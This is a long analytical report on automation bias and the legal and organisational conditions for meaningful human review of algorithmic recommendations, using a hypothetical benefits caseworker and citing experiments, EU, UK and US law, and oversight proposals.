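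Kentucky's recommendations shifted decisions towards release, but blame for ignoring a "detain" recommendation would shift them towards detention. An agency that wants braver decisions could use this effect deliberately. The results fit Albright's explanation, but they can't show what the judges were thinking. Some judges may have read the recommendation as an instruction from the state.

Researchers have used mock jurors and imaginary malpractice cases to test more directly whether others blame a professional for rejecting a computer's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give either standard or unusual care. When the system recommended standard care, participants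 judged the doctor less harshly if he had accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient if he had rejected the advice, even though he had provided standard care.

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, examined a situation closer to the caseworker's. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. The table shows the share who sided with the patient suing the radiologist.

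| AI system | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Not used** | 56% | 65% |
| **Also missed it** | 50% | 64% |
| **Found it, but the radiologist disagreed** | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share of participants who sided against the radiologist was 23 percentage points higher for the brain bleed, and 15 points higher for the cancer, when the radiologist had rejected correct advice from an AI system than when the radiologist had agreed with a system that was also wrong. Agreeing with the system gave little or no protection compared with not using one. When participants learned how often the system raised false alarms, the share against the radiologist in the brain-bleed case fell back to about half, presumably because they could see why a sensible person might have disagreed with the system.

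Caseworkers seldom face a jury. Supervisors, appeal tribunals or journalists are more likely to judge them, and supervisors at least should know how often the tool is wrong. But all three share the jurors' main difficulty: they look at one case after it has gone wrong, and don't see the many times a worker rightly ignored a false alarm.

### Blame for following the tool

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air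 France flight 447. In both, the official and public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the systems' design had made the situation hard to understand.

If Elish is right, agreeing with a recommendation can't fully protect a caseworker from blame, though it may reduce her risk. The radiology experiment supports both points. Agreeing with a mistaken system was safer than rejecting a correct one, but half or more of the participants still sided against the radiologist who agreed.

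Official descriptions of these tools make such blame easy to assign. According to the ICO, the Home Office told the person who had requested the IPIC documents that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker." That statement reassures the public that a person is in control, but it also places the blame for a mistake on the caseworker, even if they had a long queue and had to write an explanation to reject the tool's recommendation.

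Blaming workers for accepting wrong recommendations as well as for making wrong overrides would at least remove the advantage of agreeing. If Amis expects the same trouble for either mistake, she has a reason to check the recommendation. That works only if she has the time and information to check. Otherwise the blame is unfair to her and doesn't help Hale.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, suggests that it matters what people are accountable for. They again used their simulated flight task with its imperfect computer aid, but this time they made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable for how quickly they responded, for how well they did on a separate tracking task, or for nothing in particular.

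Participants who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid had failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong prompts. Accountability for speed or for the tracking task did not have this benefit. The experiment used short laboratory sessions, so it can't show whether the effect lasts through years of casework, but the difference is relevant to how offices supervise staff. Cigna's productivity dashboard made doctors accountable for their speed. A monthly report of overrides makes caseworkers accountable for disagreeing with the model, which the experiment did not test and which is a poor substitute for holding them accountable for accuracy.

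### The case for requiring reasons

Dropping the extra steps would have drawbacks too, because some departures are arbitrary or biased. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode a lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. A person who has to write down why she is treating someone differently may notice that she has no good reason, and a reviewer can compare her reasons across groups. Kentucky's judges did have to give a reason for departing, but a very brief one was enough, and such a reason takes little effort to write and gives a reviewer almost no information.

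Allegheny's approval rule may have prevented some biased departures. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that the county's tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. The pattern of errors suggests children in both groups were better off. But the score, the defaults and the approval rule were used together, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from making departures harder.

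Reasons also help designers correct the tool. Suppose an office records 300 overrides in a year, and 120 of the written reasons mention back pay. The designers then know to add a box for it to the form, so that Amis and her colleagues no longer have to correct the same mistake by hand. Swedish employment caseworkers supplied this kind of information when they recorded that a jobseeker was about to start work.

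This information is less useful if the form discourages staff from filling it in. If the paperwork halves the number of overrides, the designers may receive only 60 reports of back pay and conclude that the problem is rarer than it is. Staff may also write whatever their supervisor is most likely to accept. An office can reduce both problems by keeping the form short, letting staff write their own reason when none on the list fits, and telling them what the designers changed in response.

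Asking for reasons only when staff depart from the model's advice also misses bias in the cases where they follow it. The caseworker in the earlier example accepts 90 of 100 fraud flags on foreign claimants but only 50 of 100 on British claimants with similar files. She has to explain 10 departures in the first group and 50 in the second, and all 60 explanations may be sound. The harm to foreign claimants comes from the flags she accepted without a second look, which she did not have to explain. This is one argument for asking staff to explain some of their agreements as well.

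## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

A caseworker who accepts a recommendation because her manager counts her overrides has still formally made the decision. In Britain and the European Union, people have extra rights when no human plays a real part in a decision about them, and her signature may not count as a real part. The United States has no such general rule, though some of its insurance rules require an individual assessment or a clinician's decision. Most of these laws cover the reviewer's authority, training and information, but very few cover the targets and penalties that can discourage her from using them.

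### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping a benefit clearly does. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then protect the person's interests, normally by letting them put their case to a human and contest the result.

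The regulation does not define "solely". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by merely having an employee click on each result. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August for automatically suspending drivers it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low. The regulator, which had examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, said that a person should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. An earlier case was harder because Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the evidence before it dismissed several drivers for fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in April 2023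 that the employees' part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had.

The EU's Court of Justice gave the leading judgment on scores in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which refused to tell her how it had weighted the facts behind her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

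The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have held nobody to account, since the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision.

Suppose an outside company had calculated Peter Hale's score, and Ruth Amis's office stopped nearly every claim above the threshold. On the court's reasoning, the company might have made an automated decision about Hale even though Amis entered the final one. The court did not specify how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score for this to apply. As the example of Ashby and Barton showed, an agreement rate can't establish how heavily Amis relied on it. An adherence target would be better evidence, since it shows that the employer wants the score to determine the result. But Article 22 does not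 forbid such a target. An agency with a law authorising automated decisions could keep the target and offer the safeguards.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with the person doing the checking. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and tools that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private insurer's tool for deciding claims is not clearly on the list.

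Under Article 14, the company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any case. The company must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

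Awareness of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had read a warning about discriminatory advice followed such advice as often as other professionals followed fair advice. The duty to provide authority and support is more promising. If a manager disciplines a caseworker for overriding the tool too often, the caseworker arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. But the article does not mention targets, workloads or discipline, so a court would have to interpret "authority" and "support" to cover them.

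No court will be able to rule on the duties for high-risk AI soon. Most of them were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

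Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added rules, in force since 5 February 2026, that let organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide four safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

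A decision is solely automated under the Act if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations that specify whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

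The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A reviewer who clicked through 300 recommendations in an hour would probably fail the ordinary test, but she would satisfy this one because she had that opportunity each time.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, published five draft criteria for the ordinary test in March 2026 (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The table lists them beside invented examples of how a benefits office could fail them.

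| What the reviewer should do or have | How an office could fail |
|---|---|
| **Review the decision in time to affect the outcome** | Payment stops overnight and the caseworker opens the file a week later |
| **Be able to influence the outcome** | Her software has no way to reject a recommendation |
| **Have the discretion and authority to change the decision** | Her supervisor refuses every override |
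| **Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks** | Nobody has told her what the score predicts |
| **Take the relevant data and factors into account** | She can see the score but not the payslips |

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for each person affected. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks are still automated. If Amis reads 20 of her 60 flagged files and accepts the other 40 recommendations unread, those 40 claimants have had a solely automated decision and are entitled to the four safeguards. The office believes it makes no such decisions, so it and the claimants may not know that the safeguards apply.

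ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the same pattern among employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of these employers thought the software only supported their managers' decisions, but managers studied the high-scoring applicants and were unlikely to review the low-scoring ones. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score but only glanced at applicants marked "red" before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even if the manager made a careful decision about everyone marked "green".

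Organisations' own reports of their checking are therefore weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% said they had no oversight. Many organisations also label their systems "decision support", which keeps those systems outside the rules if the label is accurate.

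The regulator's earlier advice dealt with incentives more directly. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system. It also warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The five criteria in the 2026 draft mention neither penalties nor targets, so a caseworker might have every power in the table and still expect a bad annual review for using those powers.

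The regulator, the ICO, could still change this. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is due to follow, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance will inform it.

### The duty to find out

If Amis reviews Hale's file properly, he loses the four safeguards, however much the score influenced her decision. He keeps his ordinary right of appeal and can also ask a court to review whether the office acted lawfully. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI advice have a duty to find out whether that reliance is justified.

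The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools, so it needed to select pupils for them before the school year began. The education secretary doubted it could do so in time, particularly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

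The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The law allowed the minister to intervene only if the council was acting unreasonably, not merely because its selection procedure might be unsatisfactory. The minister had also failed to find out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

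In Hale's case, the right question is whether he is entitled to his benefit, not whether his record resembles those of people who were overpaid. Amis's phone call was a reasonable step towards answering it. Huq would extend the inquiry to the tool when its advice materially influences the decision, and officials would have to find out more about the tool the more heavily they rely on it. Amis's office might then need to know how often the tool's flags are wrong and whether the model can recognise back pay.

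Courts apply the duty cautiously. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the public body to decide how far to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq reports that the administrative law scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for decisions in which AI plays a significant part. Huq thinks it is, because a tool's reliability becomes essential information once an authority depends on it.

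A caseworker who follows the tool without thinking might also break the older rule against fettering discretion, under which an official must not give up a choice that the law requires her to make. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite a 1970 case in which the housing minister refused planning permission to extract gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let his colleague decide. A caseworker who stops every flagged payment lets the model's output determine the decision in much the same way.

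This would be hard to prove. Kazim and Tomlinson expect over-reliance to develop gradually and to be most visible in records of how often a whole group of officials departs from a system's advice. Hale has only his own file, and the government may not collect those records in enough detail or publish them. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, courts had not applied these principles to automation bias.

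Neither doctrine addresses targets directly. If a speed target left Amis no time to telephone anyone, Hale could argue that her inquiries were inadequate, and the target might help explain why. But a ruling in his favour would only require the office to decide his claim again. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described British law on AI as "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*).

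### Federal agencies and health insurers in the United States

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum on AI that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its main protections cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as whether they receive a government service. A tool can meet that definition even if a caseworker signs each decision.

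Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also monitor the tool in use, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. None of these duties limits how the agency evaluates its caseworkers. The memorandum also doesn't bind states and counties, which run the food-assistance offices and child-welfare hotlines where many American caseworkers work.

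Since January 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare Advantage plans to consider the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review a denial before the plan issues it.

In February 2024, Medicare's administrators explained that a plan may use an algorithm to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but may not end coverage on that estimate alone. The plan must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. The administrators did not address whether a plan may score its staff on how closely stays match the prediction. In the Lokken lawsuit, the patients' lawyers cite this scoring, while UnitedHealth relies on the individual review in its defence.

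Some states have added their own rules. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool that assists them must use the patient's own clinical information, not just data about groups. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

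The Arizona law covers advice from people as well as software, so it would apply to the denials that nurses prepared for Cigna's doctors. But it sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor with four minutes per case could comply if she spent them reading the file, though she might still score better on her employer's dashboard by finishing in two. Federal law also prevents states from applying such rules to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that fund their own health plans.

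### Laws that do reach incentives

A few American rules, most of which predate today's algorithmic tools, restrict how employers may judge the people who decide cases. Federal regulations forbid most employer health plans from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing claims reviewers based on how likely they are to support denying benefits. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, managed-care plans may not pay reviewers in a way that encourages them to refuse necessary care.

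These rules address pressure to deny claims, whereas an adherence target rewards agreement with the tool. An employer could argue that such a target is neutral because the tool sometimes recommends paying. That argument would be weak if the target in practice penalised only staff who were more generous than the tool. Suppose a tool recommends denying 30 of 100 claims, and reviewers working without it would deny 20. A target of 99% agreement would raise denials to about 30, even though it is not worded as a target for denials.

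Tax collection has the most direct rule on performance measures. After hearings about aggressive tax collectors, Congress passed a law in 1998 that bars the Internal Revenue Service from using enforcement results, such as the amount of tax collected, to evaluate frontline staff or set them quotas. The agency must also make fair treatment of taxpayers one of its standards for judging employees. Legislators can therefore regulate performance measures they think distort decisions, although this law would not stop the agency from scoring staff on how often they agree with a model.

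### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that lawmakers expect too much of the people who check algorithmic decisions. It examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The others stressed officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice or required their involvement to be "meaningful".

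Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, and their overrides often make decisions worse.

Green's second objection, which follows from the first, is that policies requiring human oversight legitimise flawed tools and shift responsibility to the people with the least control over them. Such a policy lets an agency use a tool that is too inaccurate to decide alone, on the assumption that staff will catch its mistakes. If they can't, claimants suffer many of the same errors, while the agency can assure critics that a person always decides. The supplier can then blame the caseworker for accepting bad advice.

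He opposes letting algorithms decide alone, and proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. If the tool violates fundamental rights or is unsuitable for the task, the agency should not use it even with oversight. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to show evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish this justification and obtain the public's approval before using the tool.

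One could reply to Green that the evidence has become less one-sided since 2022. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, for example, access to a risk score reduced children's hospital stays for injuries. But an agency that ran such a trial before adopting a tool would be doing what Green proposes, so the result weakens his pessimism more than his proposal.

Others defend human involvement for reasons besides accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a person may be there to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility, as well as to correct errors. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the person has. On this view, Amis's conversation with Hale could have value even if it did not make her decision more accurate, though it would be little comfort to him if she listened and then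 stopped his benefit because her target required it.

Green's proposal also has practical limits. A test before launch might have missed the technical fault that made Allegheny County's scores go wrong in live use. Public approval may be poor protection for benefit claimants if voters already suspect them of fraud. Testing takes time, and if the tool would have improved on what staff do without it, lives or money are lost in the meantime. An agency could address this by testing the tool on randomly chosen cases while the rest continue as before.

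### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's doubts but is more confident that better working conditions can help. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. The paper gives technical advice and does not interpret the law.

The EDPS warns against assuming that the tool will refer unusual cases to a person. In a benefits office, a model with no field for back pay can't flag a claim that needs human attention because of back pay. The EDPS also warns against assuming that explanations help people spot errors. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

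Human oversight also assumes that staff are free to disagree with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited counsellors from overriding the program. It advises organisations to ensure that staff do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding a system. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is operating automatically and to organise effective oversight accordingly.

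The last assumption is that reviewers will have what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", meaning they will try to reduce the risks to the people affected. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debts the system calculated, but many approved them without a proper check, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy.

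Removing those targets would not have made the scheme lawful. Robodebt often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government had no legal basis for calculating debts from averages alone. A conscientious reviewer could have asked for her payslips and cancelled her debt, but only someone with power over the whole scheme could have stopped it from producing more such debts.

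## Ways to protect justified departures

An agency that wants caseworkers to correct its tool's mistakes can change how it appraises their work, what they must do to depart from the tool's advice, and what they see on the screen. These changes address different causes of deference, and all of them take time or money. Most of the evidence comes from physicians and online volunteers, because researchers have tested very few of these changes on working caseworkers.

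In September 2025, two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, published *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), which makes recommendations for benefits offices. It draws on a workshop with benefit recipients, advocates, officials, and legal and technical experts. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. If an agency uses one, they want staff to have time to evaluate its output, clear authority to change it, and incentives that don't reward speed. They acknowledge that existing research does not show which forms of oversight suit benefits work or what training staff need.

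### Appraising accuracy instead of agreement

The simplest change is to leave agreement with the tool out of individual appraisals. Ruth Amis could then override a flag without the disagreement counting against her in her annual review. But if her review measures only how many cases she closes, she still has a reason to agree quickly, so the office also needs to measure whether decisions are right.

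It could get one from a blind audit, in which experienced reviewers decide a random sample of files again without seeing the tool's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. The reviewers still need the caseworker's notes. Without the note about Peter Hale's back pay, a reviewer would see an unexplained rise in income and might count Amis's correct decision as an error. Because the notes may mention the tool's score, somebody has to remove it from them as well as from the rest of the file.

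An audit that left out decisions that agreed with the tool could make the better of two caseworkers look worse. Suppose Amis and a colleague, Tom Reed, each decide 500 claims a year, and the tool is wrong about 50 of each person's claims.

| | Amis | Reed |
|---|---|---|
| **Overrides** | 60 | 10 |
| **Wrong overrides** | 20 | 1 |
| **Agreements** | 440 | 490 |
| **Wrong agreements** | 10 | 41 |
| **All wrong decisions** | 30 | 42 |

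An audit of overrides alone would show that a third of Amis's were wrong, compared with a tenth of Reed's, but it would miss the 41 cases in which Reed wrongly agreed with the model. Amis's manager would probably tell her to work more like Reed, and if she did, she would make 12 more mistakes a year.

Auditors can still check overrides more often than agreements, provided they scale up the results. If they read half of Amis's overrides and find 10 errors, they estimate 20 in total. If they read a fifth of her agreements, or 88 files, and find two errors, they estimate 10. But by chance they could easily have found one or four errors in those 88 files, which would change the estimate to 5 or 20. At 25 minutes a file, the audit would take 49 hours for Amis alone.

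Reviewing a sample of 400 files from the whole office would take about 167 hours. If 7% of the office's decisions were wrong, the sample would estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Managers could use the result to judge the office and to show staff real examples of missed errors, but it would be too imprecise to rank individuals.

Some experiments support holding people accountable for accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people who were accountable for accuracy followed fewer wrong prompts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice gave more correct answers when money depended on their answers, apparently because they were more willing to override the advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, however, people with more at stake tended to follow wrong advice more often. A bonus for individual accuracy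 would also require measuring each person's accuracy more precisely than an affordable audit can.

To reduce fear of blame, an office could promise not to discipline a caseworker for a departure that turns out badly, as long as she recorded an honest reason and made reasonable checks. She would still be answerable for ignoring evidence or treating similar claimants differently. The same standard should apply when she follows the tool's advice, because otherwise she would have a reason to protect herself by overriding flags she had no grounds to doubt.

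Such a promise binds only the employer, so a public inquiry could still blame the caseworker. The case for the promise rests on reasoning about how blame affects people, and no one appears to have run a trial of it with caseworkers.

### Equal steps and enough time

Small differences in effort can affect whether people correct a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

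An office can remove this difference by asking caseworkers to record the fact that settled each case, whether they override the flag ("back pay, see employer's letter") or agree with it ("new job, confirmed by claimant"). If each reason took Amis four minutes, explaining her 46 agreements would add 184 minutes a month. One-line reasons taking 30 seconds each would take her half an hour for all 60 flags, but people who write 60 such lines a month may start pasting in the same one. The office could instead ask for a fuller reason in a random fifth of cases. The annotation experiment supports making corrections easier, but it doesn't show that adding equal paperwork to both choices improves decisions.

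A caseworker needs time to look for reasons to depart from the tool's recommendation. Suppose an office guarantees a 25-minute review whenever the tool recommends stopping a benefit, and allows 5 minutes for other cases. If a third of recommendations are to stop, a caseworker with 450 minutes a day can handle about 38 cases. An office that receives 45 cases a day per caseworker has to hire more people or let a queue build up.

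Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say staff numbers should rise with caseloads, and that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies expect from AI. They suggest an agency consider presuming in the claimant's favour when it can't review cases in time. This would protect people like Hale from losing their income while they wait. It could also leave some people with an overpayment that the agency later tries to recover, so it would need to decide in advance who bears that cost.

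Staff also need a way to report a fault in the tool, separate from the override that corrects one case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They want senior staff to fix the system so that frontline workers don't have to adjust each case. They also recommend that senior staff get technical advice from someone other than the supplier.

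Override rates can help managers find problems if they compare rates by office instead of by individual, because circulating each caseworker's rate would itself put pressure on staff. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think a sudden fall in overrides should prompt senior staff to find out why. Suppose one office's rate drops from 20% to 8% in the month after a new manager arrives, while the tool and the claims stay the same. The manager may be putting pressure on staff.

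Office averages can hide a caseworker who follows the tool more readily against some groups than others. An auditor outside the caseworker's line of management could check individual records for such patterns and pass on only the cases that need investigating.

### Deciding before the advice appears

If Amis has to record her own view of a file before the score appears, she has to read the evidence first and can't start from the score. Researchers call requirements like this cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before they accept advice.

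In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early experiment that predates current AI models, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed online volunteers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some volunteers saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The analysis covered 199 people.

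When the system picked the wrong ingredient, volunteers who saw its advice straight away followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those who had to answer first, wait for the advice or click to see it followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. Volunteers with no AI system got the same questions right 49% of the time, so these extra steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

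The prompts did not improve overall accuracy, which was 56% without them and 57% with them. The system was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the rest must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. The prompts may have made people doubt good advice as well as bad. They also made the system seem more complex, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists who first judged each image on their own were still sometimes swayed by wrong advice.

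*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. One group could use a version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other group made their own diagnosis first, then gave it to the model, which produced a second opinion and compared the two. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who worked alone first scored 82%. With conventional resources only, the average was 75%.

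The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance. Physicians who used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first when only final diagnoses and next steps were counted. The trial planted no errors in the model's advice, and the model was at least as accurate as the physicians, so the trial provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects people from bad advice. It suggests that delaying the advice can reduce the benefit when the advice is good.

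Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Without six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the average difference was 92 seconds. If deciding first added the same time in casework, 30 cases a day would take 28 to 46 minutes longer.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the physicians' diagnoses influenced the model, despite its instructions to analyse each case independently. A caseworker who types her view into a chatbot may therefore get her own opinion back with better arguments. The office could avoid this by having the software store her view and send the model only the case.

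Child-welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, formed a view before they opened the risk score and usually kept that view afterward. No teams saw the score first, so the effect of the order is unknown. Deciding first is most useful when the caseworker has information that the model lacks. If she is guessing, deciding first may only make her attached to her guess.

### Explanations and warnings

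An explanation could help a caseworker find the mistake in a recommendation, or persuade her that there isn't one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an American experiment that tested this with hospital clinicians before the current generation of models. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations. The difference was not statistically significant.

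Explanations seem to reduce reliance on wrong advice only when checking them is easier than solving the problem from scratch, according to five experiments with 731 people reported in *AI Watchdog*. If Hale's claim is flagged with "income up 49%" as the main factor, Amis can easily check that as long as she can open the payslips, but she has no way to check a paragraph about his resemblance to past claimants.

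*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in three small studies. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw an AI system's answer, and was 49% after they also saw its explanation. The answer alone did not change their confidence, but the explanation raised it without improving their accuracy.

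The result was different for verbal logic questions from a law-school admission test, 60% of which the AI system answered correctly. Participants who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%. The group with explanations corrected 47.5% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for the group without, but each group had only 20 people. Reading a benefit rule is more like answering a logic question than solving a visual puzzle, so explanations may be more useful for chatbots that answer policy questions than for risk scores.

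A worker who is warned about a particular answer knows where to spend her time. In a trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each answer, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

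The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. A benefits office would also struggle to apply the method to Hale's claim. If the form has no field for back pay, three other models that read the same form will probably make the same mistake, and the light will be green despite the error.

Training alone leaves much of the problem unsolved. In another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9%, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't measure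 how much the course helped.

### Showing advice only where it helps

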